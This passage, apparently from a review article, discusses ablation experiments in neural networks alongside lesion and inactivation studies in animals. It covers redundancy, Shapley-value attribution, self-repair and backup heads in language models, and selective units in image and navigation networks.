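| GPT-2 Small | Agent | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Agent | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 | 0.0 |
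| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 | +0.4 |

At a threshold of five points, the agent units are necessary in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium. The time results point in the opposite direction, so the agent results don't show that larger models generally depend less on units of this kind. A finding about one model and one role therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Griffiths and Musolesi used the retrained version on four smaller models they had trained themselves. Removing agent units lowered the score on agent questions by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, and raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. They suggest that the units interfere with the task in larger models. This evidence is weak, because each figure comes from a single training run. The largest model also scored only 9.6 on agent questions before the ablation, compared with 65.8 on the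 whole task in the main experiment, so its gain could easily reflect differences between training runs.

No model went through both versions, so the study separates the two questions but doesn't compare their answers. Running both versions on the same model would be more informative. If accuracy fell in the frozen model but recovered after retraining, the model would normally use the units but could learn to do without them. If accuracy fell only in the retrained version, the units would matter for learning the task but not for performing it, just as rats need the motor cortex to learn to press a lever but not to keep doing it.

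Retraining may bring the removed units back unless researchers keep them at zero throughout. The model has also already been pretrained with the units in place, so even a large drop in performance would not show that it originally needed them to learn about roles. With enough retraining, a model may recover from almost any small ablation, which shows that other units can support the skill but not that they did so before.

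### The parallel with lesions and muscimol

Ablating units in a frozen network is closer to injecting muscimol than to making a lesion, although Cui and colleagues call their ablations "computational lesions". Ablation and muscimol both suddenly remove activity from a system that has learned to work with it, so both can produce off-target effects. Ablating units and then retraining the network is more like making a lesion and then allowing weeks of recovery and practice.

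The network with the constant offset behaves much like the zebra finches' song circuit. Zeroing *a* ruins the network's performance even though *a* supplies no information it needs, just as silencing Nif disrupts an adult bird's song. Changing the network's bias from −5 to 0 restores its performance, and the birds' HVC neurons may recover in a similar way by lowering their firing thresholds. In both cases, the removed part is permissive. A researcher can find this out in a network by switching from zero ablation to mean ablation, but a neuroscientist has no simple way to hold thousands of neurons at their average firing rates.

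Ablation also avoids several problems that complicate animal experiments. A drug may miss part of the target area or spread beyond it, which is why the size of the injections mattered so much in the dispute over LIP. An ablation changes exactly the activations the researcher specifies. It is fully reversible, so the researcher can test the intact and damaged network on the same problem, then repeat the test with hundreds of other sets of units. No animal could go through so many lesions, and even after a reversible drug wears off, the animal has learned something from the session.

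Unlike the monkeys that gradually overcame their bias after LIP inactivation, a frozen network cannot learn to compensate for lost units, so its errors will not decrease as it works through more problems. Later layers can still make up for some of the loss while processing a single text, an effect known as self-repair, so the effect of removing a unit can understate its contribution.

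## Redundancy and joint contribution

Removing one unit at a time can miss units that matter, because the rest of the network may manage without any one of them. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and two units together raise accuracy to 90%. The skill could depend on them in two ways:

| | Either unit is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
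| Accuracy with neither unit | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with one unit | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both units | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from removing one unit | 0 points | 40 points |
| Loss from removing both units | 40 points | 40 points |

Suppose removing two units together lowers performance by 40 points. If either unit is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so a researcher who tested units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers performance by 40 points, and adding the two losses gives 80 points, twice what the pair contributes.

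Researchers can tell the cases apart by removing both units and subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss. The result is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40 in the first case and 40 − 40 − 40 = −40 in the second. But a large network has too many pairs to test. The test would also miss three interchangeable units, since removing any two leaves the third.

Recordings can miss units that a network needs jointly. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe two on-off units and a label that depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither activation on its own predicts the label better than chance, so a score like Wang and colleagues' predictivity would select neither unit, even though a network that relied on the pair would need both.

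Brains can also have redundant parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes experiments on ALM, an area of the mouse's frontal cortex where activity predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced ALM in one hemisphere, its normal activity returned soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, that activity had not recovered by the time the animal had to respond. Apparently, either hemisphere can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

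### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. For a network, imagine starting with no units and adding them one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which performance rises when that unit joins, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

Here n is the number of units, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units that come before unit i in a given order, and V(S) is performance when only the units in S are working.

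Two units can be added to the network in two orders. If either unit is enough, the first one added contributes 40 points and the second contributes nothing. If the network needs both, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 40 points. Each unit comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value, the average of its two contributions, is 20 points in both cases.

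Researchers need to report a unit's Shapley value alongside its single-removal effect, which is the amount the unit adds when it joins after all the others. If the Shapley value is 20, a removal effect of zero suggests redundancy, while an effect of 40 suggests joint dependence.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) explain in *Neuron Shapley* that this is the only way of dividing credit that meets several reasonable conditions. For example, interchangeable units get equal credit, and a unit that never changes performance gets none. The values also add up to the whole group's contribution, here 40 points. A small value can still be misleading, because 100 interchangeable units would get only 0.4 points each.

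### Estimating the values by experiment

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis estimates each unit's Shapley value from a random sample of removal orders. Researchers remove units one after another in each order, measure performance at every step, and credit each unit with the drop in performance that follows its removal. They then average each unit's credits across the orders.

The amount of computation needed depends on the number of units and the precision required. In the either-or example, a unit's credit is 0 in half the orders and 40 in the other half, so the standard error after p orders is 20/√p. That is 2 points with 100 orders and about 0.6 with 1,000.

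Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used 1,000 orders to analyse Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose feed-forward layers consist of 256 blocks called experts. This required about 256,000 damaged versions of the model and took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. Just one order of Llama2-7B's 352,256 feed-forward units, analysed individually, would take more tests than all 1,000 orders of Mixtral's experts.

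Ghorbani and Zou reduced the amount of computation in two ways. They stopped working through an order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and they stopped sampling a unit once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a small image network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most units.

They then applied the method to Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, which are units that apply the same weights across the whole image. Setting the ten filters with the highest Shapley values to their mean outputs lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and doing so for the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The top filters were therefore jointly necessary by almost any threshold for the drop in accuracy. However, accuracy fell on all kinds of images, so these filters may support image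 processing in general rather than one particular skill.

Training can affect how widely a skill is spread across a network's units. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, with or without a penalty on large weights. They ranked the units by Shapley value and set the top 40 to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in the networks trained with the penalty, but only to about 50% in those trained without it. Removing the other 160 units instead did not reduce accuracy in the networks trained with the penalty, and reduced it slightly in the others.

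In Mixtral, one expert in the first layer contributed heavily to arithmetic, language identification and recall of capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues then ranked experts by their contribution to simpler arithmetic and tested the model on school maths problems. Accuracy, normally about 65%, fell by 14% when they removed the 70 lowest-ranked experts and to zero when they removed the top 40. Early-layer experts contributed to all the tasks, so the drop to zero could reflect general damage to the model rather than a specific loss of maths ability.

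### Activity as a guide to contribution

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to test how well a unit's activity indicates its contribution. Fakhar and colleagues trained a network of 36 units to continue a chaotic series of numbers. Training changed only the readout, and the network's output fed back into its units. They calculated each unit's Shapley contribution to the output at every time step, then correlated it with the unit's activity.

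The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, even among units with very similar activity. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was large. Readout weights explained part of the mismatch, since a large weight can turn a small fluctuation in activity into a large change in output.

The nearly silent unit's contribution may also have come partly from feedback, because removing even a weak signal from a chaotic system can change everything that follows. The study measured contributions to the output, not to its accuracy, so a large contribution doesn't mean the unit improved the predictions. The study is good evidence that activity can be a poor guide to contribution, but it doesn't show how often this happens in larger networks.

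### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, later layers make up for an ablated part. This happens within a single text, much faster than the monkeys compensated for LIP inactivation or the mice's sound maps recovered. *The Hydra Effect* was the first paper to measure self-repair systematically, in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. Other researchers had already found "backup" attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in GPT-2 small.

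The Chinchilla experiment used 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers ablated each attention layer in turn by resampling it, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit, or score, of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response.

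At most layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large if later layers depended on the ablated one. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual after the ablation, and some feed-forward layers that normally lowered the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause.

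Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

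Some self-repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over. Before producing its output, a language model divides its hidden state by a number proportional to the state's overall size. Removing an attention head often makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the amplification is 2%. Removing the head changes the logit to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair.

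### Backups and counterweights

Other cases look more like true redundancy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 small and the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the right name. The right name's lead over the wrong one was 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

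Gong and colleagues proved that, in an intact model, a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activation and a single-ablation effect of zero. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect before and after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the either-or example, the second unit's effect would grow from 0 to 40 points after the first was removed.

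The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing and not just on how much damage their removal did. The method requires researchers to know the primary set in advance, which they rarely do for a newly labelled skill neuron.

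*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many components whose contribution rises after an ablation are counterweights that were already opposing the ablated signal, not backups that have switched on. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 3. Removing the first unit leaves the second with nothing to oppose, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts the 2-point difference as repair, though no unit has taken over the first one's role. In this case, the small ablation effect accurately measures the first unit's overall contribution.

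To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two "core" units that strongly affected the answer. Giving these units the activations they had on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. The researchers then varied the core signal in steps, with a dose λ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for its opposite. They predicted that each later component's contribution would follow a straight line:

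E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes without the core signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay level and then rise.

Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. But the researchers had chosen components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

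The equation also shows how a counterweight can look like a dormant backup. If "own" is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the core signal is removed. A single ablation can't distinguish it from a backup that switches on. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit behaved as counterweights, so some of the circuit's "backups" may have been active all along.

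Both kinds of response can occur in one model. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less.

Layers can also oppose each other when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. This makes it more plausible that this existing opposition explains self-repair. But GPT-2, where backup heads were first found, was one of the two exceptions, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain every case.

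### Cumulative ablation

Removing more and more units can reveal redundancy that removing a single unit does not. Amjad and colleagues did this in image networks, setting units to zero in order of how informative their activations were about an image's category. One of their networks sorted small colour photographs into ten categories. In its fourth hidden layer, which had 500 units, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify images, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

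In the third layer, by contrast, about 70 units were active. Removing them all abolished classification, while removing all the others had almost no effect. The 70 were therefore jointly necessary, and also sufficient as long as the other layers remained intact.

When units are removed one after another, the drop in accuracy at each step depends on the order of removal. If either of two units is enough for the task, accuracy falls only when the second is removed, whichever unit that is, so the drop can't be credited to that unit alone. A cumulative curve follows a single order, while a Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over all possible orders.

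Rankings that mix layers can be especially misleading. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, second-layer units were individually more informative than first-layer units, but also more redundant. Removing the least informative units across the whole network therefore mostly removed first-layer units that the second layer depended on, and did more damage than removing units at random. Within each layer, however, removing the more informative units generally did more harm. Amjad and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

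### Neurons that the test always keeps

Tests of sufficiency can also go wrong because the neurons that the experimenter never removes may do the task by themselves. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ApproxBrain*, using simulations based on the fruit fly's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. They searched for small sets of neurons that could reproduce a normal response in the motor neurons. The search always kept the motor neurons and the neurons that received the stimulus, since there would be no task without them.

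In a model of part of the nerve cord, the search removed all 2,416 neurons that it was allowed to remove, and the response hardly changed. The test could show very little about whether the fly needs those neurons, because the 72 protected neurons alone produced 95% of the normal response. That percentage depended on the model's assumptions, and it was only 37% in a version where every neuron was excitatory.

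The table compares this circuit with two other models.

| Model | Neurons always kept | Neurons open to removal | Result with only the kept neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve-cord circuit | 72 | 2,416 | 95% of the normal response |
| Walking circuit | 145 | 4,459 | Failed all 32 tests |
| Whole nervous system | 18,752 | 157,670 | 25% of the normal response; failed every test |

In the walking model, adding just three neurons to the protected set restored the rhythm in all 32 tests. Removing any one of the three did as much damage as removing all of them, as in the example where the network needs both units. A fourth neuron could partly replace one of the three, but the substitution raised the average loss from 0.017 to 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replaced neuron therefore counts as necessary if the permitted loss is 0.05, but not if it is 0.10.

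In the whole nervous system, adding 93 chosen neurons was enough to pass, but only under a standard that allowed losing half the response. Adding 788 random neurons did worse. These results come from simulations, so they don't establish which neurons a living fly needs.

The same baseline would help interpret Wang and colleagues' experiment on RoBERTa, which kept only the top 2% of units in nine layers but left the rest of the model intact. If they had also fixed the top 2% at their means, they could have measured how much of the remaining accuracy depended on those units.

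## Selective units in image and navigation networks

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether image networks depend most on their most selective units. An image network sorts pictures into classes, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", so researchers can measure a unit's selectivity by comparing its activations across classes. Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

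Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit with a mean of 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, so it would not suit the gated units in Qwen, whose activations can be negative.

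Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit carrying a little information about every class has a low selectivity index. The index also ignores how strongly a unit responds. A unit with mean activations of 6 and 2 has an index of 0.5, and so does one with means of 0.06 and 0.02, but removing the second would change the next layer's input a hundred times less if the output weights were the same.

### Removing selective units one at a time

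Morcos and colleagues set single units to zero in three kinds of network and measured how much the loss rose on test images. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

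Layer depth could explain part of the negative correlation, because units in later layers were more selective, while removing units from early layers did more damage. Pooling the layers could therefore mislead, as it did in Amjad and colleagues' networks. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the correlation was still negative in early layers but absent in later ones.

Morcos and colleagues also looked at batch normalisation, a training method that rescales activations. It made units less selective and networks more robust to having more and more units removed. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. This evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation changes much else about how a network learns.

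How much a network depends on single units also varies with what it has learned. Networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

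### Losses on single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues argued that total accuracy can hide large losses on individual classes. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to sort photographs of places into 365 classes, and tested it on 200 new photographs per class. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered total accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also worsened performance on fountains and hot springs.

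Total accuracy is the average over all 365 classes. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every bedroom but didn't affect the other classes, total accuracy would fall by at most 100/365, or 0.27 percentage points.

This argument is weaker for networks with few classes. With ten classes, failing completely on one could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, so Morcos and colleagues' tests on digits and CIFAR-10 should have detected a unit essential for a single class. Redundancy is a more likely explanation for those results. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about half the units in one layer before a network of this kind stopped working.

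Looking only at the worst-hit class also exaggerates the effect of an ablation. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on a random 10% of photographs, with gains and losses equally likely. Accuracy on a class of 200 photographs would then typically shift by about 2 percentage points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose 6 or 7 points by chance. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Chance could account for part of the smaller losses, but it can't plausibly explain losses of 23 or 50 points on classes that match what the unit responds to.

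Zhou and colleagues also compared single units with random mixtures of units. To remove a mixture, they rotated the layer's activations into new coordinates, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a single unit damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture did. This control partly accounts for chance, because the researchers picked the worst-hit class in both cases.

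The class selectivity index predicted losses on single classes better than total losses. Zhou and colleagues describe its relationship with the worst class loss as particularly strong, but Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, put the correlation at only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

A unit's selectivity also gives some indication of which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the selectivity of units in three networks, then used it to predict the most affected class for each unit in two others. It was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Because most predictions were still wrong, a unit's preferred class is not a reliable guide to which class depends on it most.

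Removing groups of units had larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference. Because they chose the units by how much damage removal caused, the result shows that a class can depend on a few units, but it doesn't show that selectivity would have identified those units.

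*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, others for particular classes, and some not at all. Whether a unit counts as necessary therefore depends on which skill the researcher tests. At a threshold of five percentage points, AlexNet's bed unit is necessary for recognising bedrooms but not for classifying places in general.

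The training method also affects this specialisation. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one of its units did much less damage to the worst-hit class, while removing units from the layer below did more.

### Changing selectivity during training

To test whether networks have to develop selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made selectivity part of what the network was trained to change:

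loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity.

Training reduces the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The researchers averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, whose units have to be selective for a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network | Training images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
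|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose by 2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α, and dropped from about 52% to about 25% when α was 5. Discouraging selectivity with an equally large α did much less harm or even helped, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to adding a strong extra goal to training. Leavitt and Morcos also ruled out another explanation, that units had stopped responding to most images.

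A network might remain selective despite the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units. For example, two units could each respond to many classes while the difference between them responded to only one. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units that was most selective. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the most selective combinations were about as selective with the penalty as without it. A network has to produce signals that distinguish the classes at some point to classify images correctly, but these experiments show that single units in the earlier layers need not carry much of that signal.

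A few highly selective units could also remain after mean selectivity was reduced. ResNet20 normally had a mean selectivity of 0.22 on CIFAR-10, so a 2.5-fold reduction left a mean of about 0.09. Far fewer such units could remain after the 20-fold reduction, but that reduction slightly lowered performance.

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their conclusion is about whether a network must develop selectivity during training, whereas an ablation tests whether a trained network needs particular units. AlexNet can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network could learn to do so without one. Similarly, Arlt and colleagues found that mice with different earlier training performed a simple maze task equally well but needed different parts of the cortex to do it.

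The penalty changes every unit at once and lets the whole network adjust, so it can't show which units an ordinary network uses. Its effects therefore don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' results.

The answer may also depend on what the units are selective for. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which removing units highly selective for orientation, such as the angle of an edge, impaired classification more than removing less selective ones. Edges help identify many kinds of object, so these units could matter for total accuracy in a way that a unit selective for beds does not.

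### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

Some of the best-known selective neurons in the brain respond to an animal's position. Besides place cells, there are head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, and border cells, which fire near the edge of an enclosure. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks that had learned only to recognise objects.

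Researchers built a virtual laboratory and took pictures from 289 positions on a grid, facing 24 directions at each. They fed the pictures to several image networks and classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. Many units qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most of these qualified as more than one type. Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random weights. A place-like response can therefore arise from processing pictures of a room, without training in navigation.

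Luo and colleagues then trained a decoder to estimate position, direction and distance to the nearest wall from a weighted sum of the units' activations. It did much better than chance on views from positions it had not seen. They ranked the units by how closely they resembled each cell type, left out the highest-ranked ones and trained a new decoder on the rest. The error changed little even when they left out a large proportion of these units, and leaving out random units had a similar effect. Leaving out the units with the largest decoder weights increased the error more, but some decoding was still possible.

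The experiment by Luo and colleagues supports the claim that other units contain enough information to replace the excluded ones. This is narrower than their conclusion that spatial cell types may be superfluous for spatial cognition. Each new decoder could learn to use the remaining units. A decoder with fixed weights might have failed without the place-like units, because nothing would have replaced their contribution to its output. Many of the remaining units probably also had some spatial selectivity, since the researchers removed the highest-ranked units first.

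One of the three eLife reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* objected that decoding position from many weakly selective units is neither surprising nor a test of spatial cognition. The reviewer proposed having the network perform a navigation task and then lesioning its selective units. The reviewer also noted that the place-like units were less selective than real place cells, and that few of them responded to position regardless of direction. Finally, the reviewer cited experiments that manipulate place cells directly, including Robinson and colleagues' work on mice.

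Another reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep responding in the dark, which an image-based network can't explain. A third found the case against a special role for these cell types convincing. The journal's editors called the findings important but the evidence incomplete.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had proposed a null hypothesis and had not meant to model the brain. Their hypothesis was that a system with no special spatial function can produce units that look like spatial cells. This is a persuasive warning against inferring a function from recordings, but it doesn't show that an animal could navigate without its place cells.

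Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues, in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, came closer to the test that the reviewer wanted. They studied networks that had learned path integration, or keeping track of position from one's own movements. Some units resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, or border cells. Others had no simple pattern. Removing either kind of unit did little harm to the networks' performance, and the difference between the two was very small. Because these networks had learned a spatial task, this is better evidence that units with clear labels need not have a special role.

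### Agents that choose their own movements

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric*, trained agents to navigate a virtual room by sight. In a "guidance" task, the goal was invisible but always in the same place, so the agent had to use the coloured walls as landmarks. In an "aiming" task, a red cylinder marked the goal, which moved every ten trials.

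Some agents could choose between allocentric actions, which used directions fixed to the room, like "go north", and egocentric actions, which were relative to the agent, like "turn left". These agents mostly chose allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming. Other agents trained with only one kind of action.

The layer just before the choice of action had 50 units. In agents that used allocentric actions for guidance, many of these units became place-like, meaning they were active in one part of the room regardless of direction. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added noise to units of different types and counted how often the agent still reached the goal. In allocentric guidance, noise in place-like units did the most damage, whether it was added to one unit or the whole group. In aiming, disturbing a single unit of any type was catastrophic.

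Noise may exaggerate how much these agents need each unit. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng had applied dropout to the same layer during training, switching off 35% of its 50 units at a time, so the agents should be able to cope with losing one. If noise in a single unit made an agent fail, the likely cause is the false signal the noise introduced. They also scaled the noise to the highest activation in the layer rather than to each unit's own activity, which raises the same problem as Wang and colleagues' unscaled noise. Setting units to zero would be a better test of whether the agent needs them.

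Place-like units stood out in guidance, but no type of unit did in aiming. This difference still suggests that the agent's choices were especially sensitive to place-like units when it had to find an unmarked location.

Place-like units were not necessary for learning the guidance task, however. Agents restricted to egocentric actions learned it about as fast without developing any, and their final performance was only slightly worse. But they did worse when they had to start from new positions, especially in larger rooms. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that these agents had memorised sequences of actions. Tests using only familiar starting positions would have missed most of the difference. The agents also differed in the type of action they could take, so the poorer performance can't be attributed to the lack of place-like units alone.

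Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues studied learned movements in a simulated rat in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019). One of the four tasks was based on the lever-press experiment in which trained rats kept their skill without a motor cortex. The virtual rodent had to touch an orb twice with a forepaw, about 800 milliseconds apart. With one version of the trained network, the rodent did a spinning jump as part of this routine.

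The network had a "core" layer, which processed what the rodent saw and felt, followed by "policy" layers that produced its movements. Merel and colleagues ranked units by how much their activity changed during the jump, and held the chosen units at their mean activity between the two touches. Doing this to 64 units in the final policy layer left the rodent unable to perform the jump properly. When they held core units instead, the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb.

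The policy layers also received signals directly from the rodent's body sensors, which may be why it could still jump without normal activity in the core. The core still contributed to the task, because the rodent needed to land in the right place, but checking only whether it jumped would not have shown this.

Each layer had 128 units, and Merel and colleagues disabled 64 of them in the final policy layer, the last layer before the movement commands. Disabling any other half of that layer might also have stopped the jump. They compared layers with each other, but disabling 64 random units from the same layer would show whether the jump depended on the chosen ones. They tested only two trained networks.

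They also tried to evoke movements by replacing units' activity with the pattern recorded during a natural movement. This sometimes made the rodent spin, and did so more reliably when the units were in layers closer to the output, but the effect depended on the rodent's posture and what it was already doing. In Kupfermann and Weiss's terms, these units would fail a strict test of sufficiency, because the same activity did not always produce the movement.

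### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the researchers measured and in whether the rest of the system could adapt.

| Study | Intervention | Could the rest adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Set single units to zero | No | Selectivity did not predict a greater total loss |
| Zhou and colleagues | Set single units to zero | No | Large losses on some classes |
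| Leavitt and Morcos | Discouraged selectivity in training | Yes | Little or no total loss |
| Luo and colleagues | Left out place-like units | Yes, with a new decoder | Little effect on decoding |
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | Added noise to place-like units | No | Largest effect in allocentric guidance |
| Merel and colleagues | Held 64 movement-related units at their means | No | Jump disrupted |

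Selective units seemed dispensable whenever the rest of the system could learn to do without them. When the network was frozen and could not adapt, the results were mixed. For selective units to look necessary in a frozen network, the measure has to be specific enough to detect the loss, as Zhou and colleagues showed, and no other units can already be doing the same job. An agent with 50 units in its last hidden layer probably has fewer such backups than a large image network.

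A unit's closeness to the output may also matter, because fewer later layers remain to make up for its loss. This could help explain why the virtual rodent's jump depended more on the final policy layer than on the core. But it isn't a general rule. In Morcos and colleagues' image networks, removing early units did more damage than removing later ones. Every later layer in those networks had to work with what the early layers supplied, whereas the virtual rodent's policy layers had other sources of information.

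Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's guidance agent would be well suited to distinguishing between these explanations. Researchers could set its place-like units to zero, compare the result with removing the same number of other units, and then retrain only the weights used to choose actions while keeping the removed units at zero. Recovery after retraining would show that the other units carried enough information to find the goal. If performance barely dropped even before retraining, the noise probably caused the damage in the original experiment.

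## Testing skill units in language models

To test whether a language model needs certain units for a skill, researchers must first choose which units to remove. They can rank units by activation, meaning how strongly they respond when the model uses the skill, or by effect, meaning how much removing them should change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found their skill neurons by ranking activation, as did Zhao and colleagues with their arithmetic unit. More recent studies have tried both approaches on much larger models.

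### Contrast localizers

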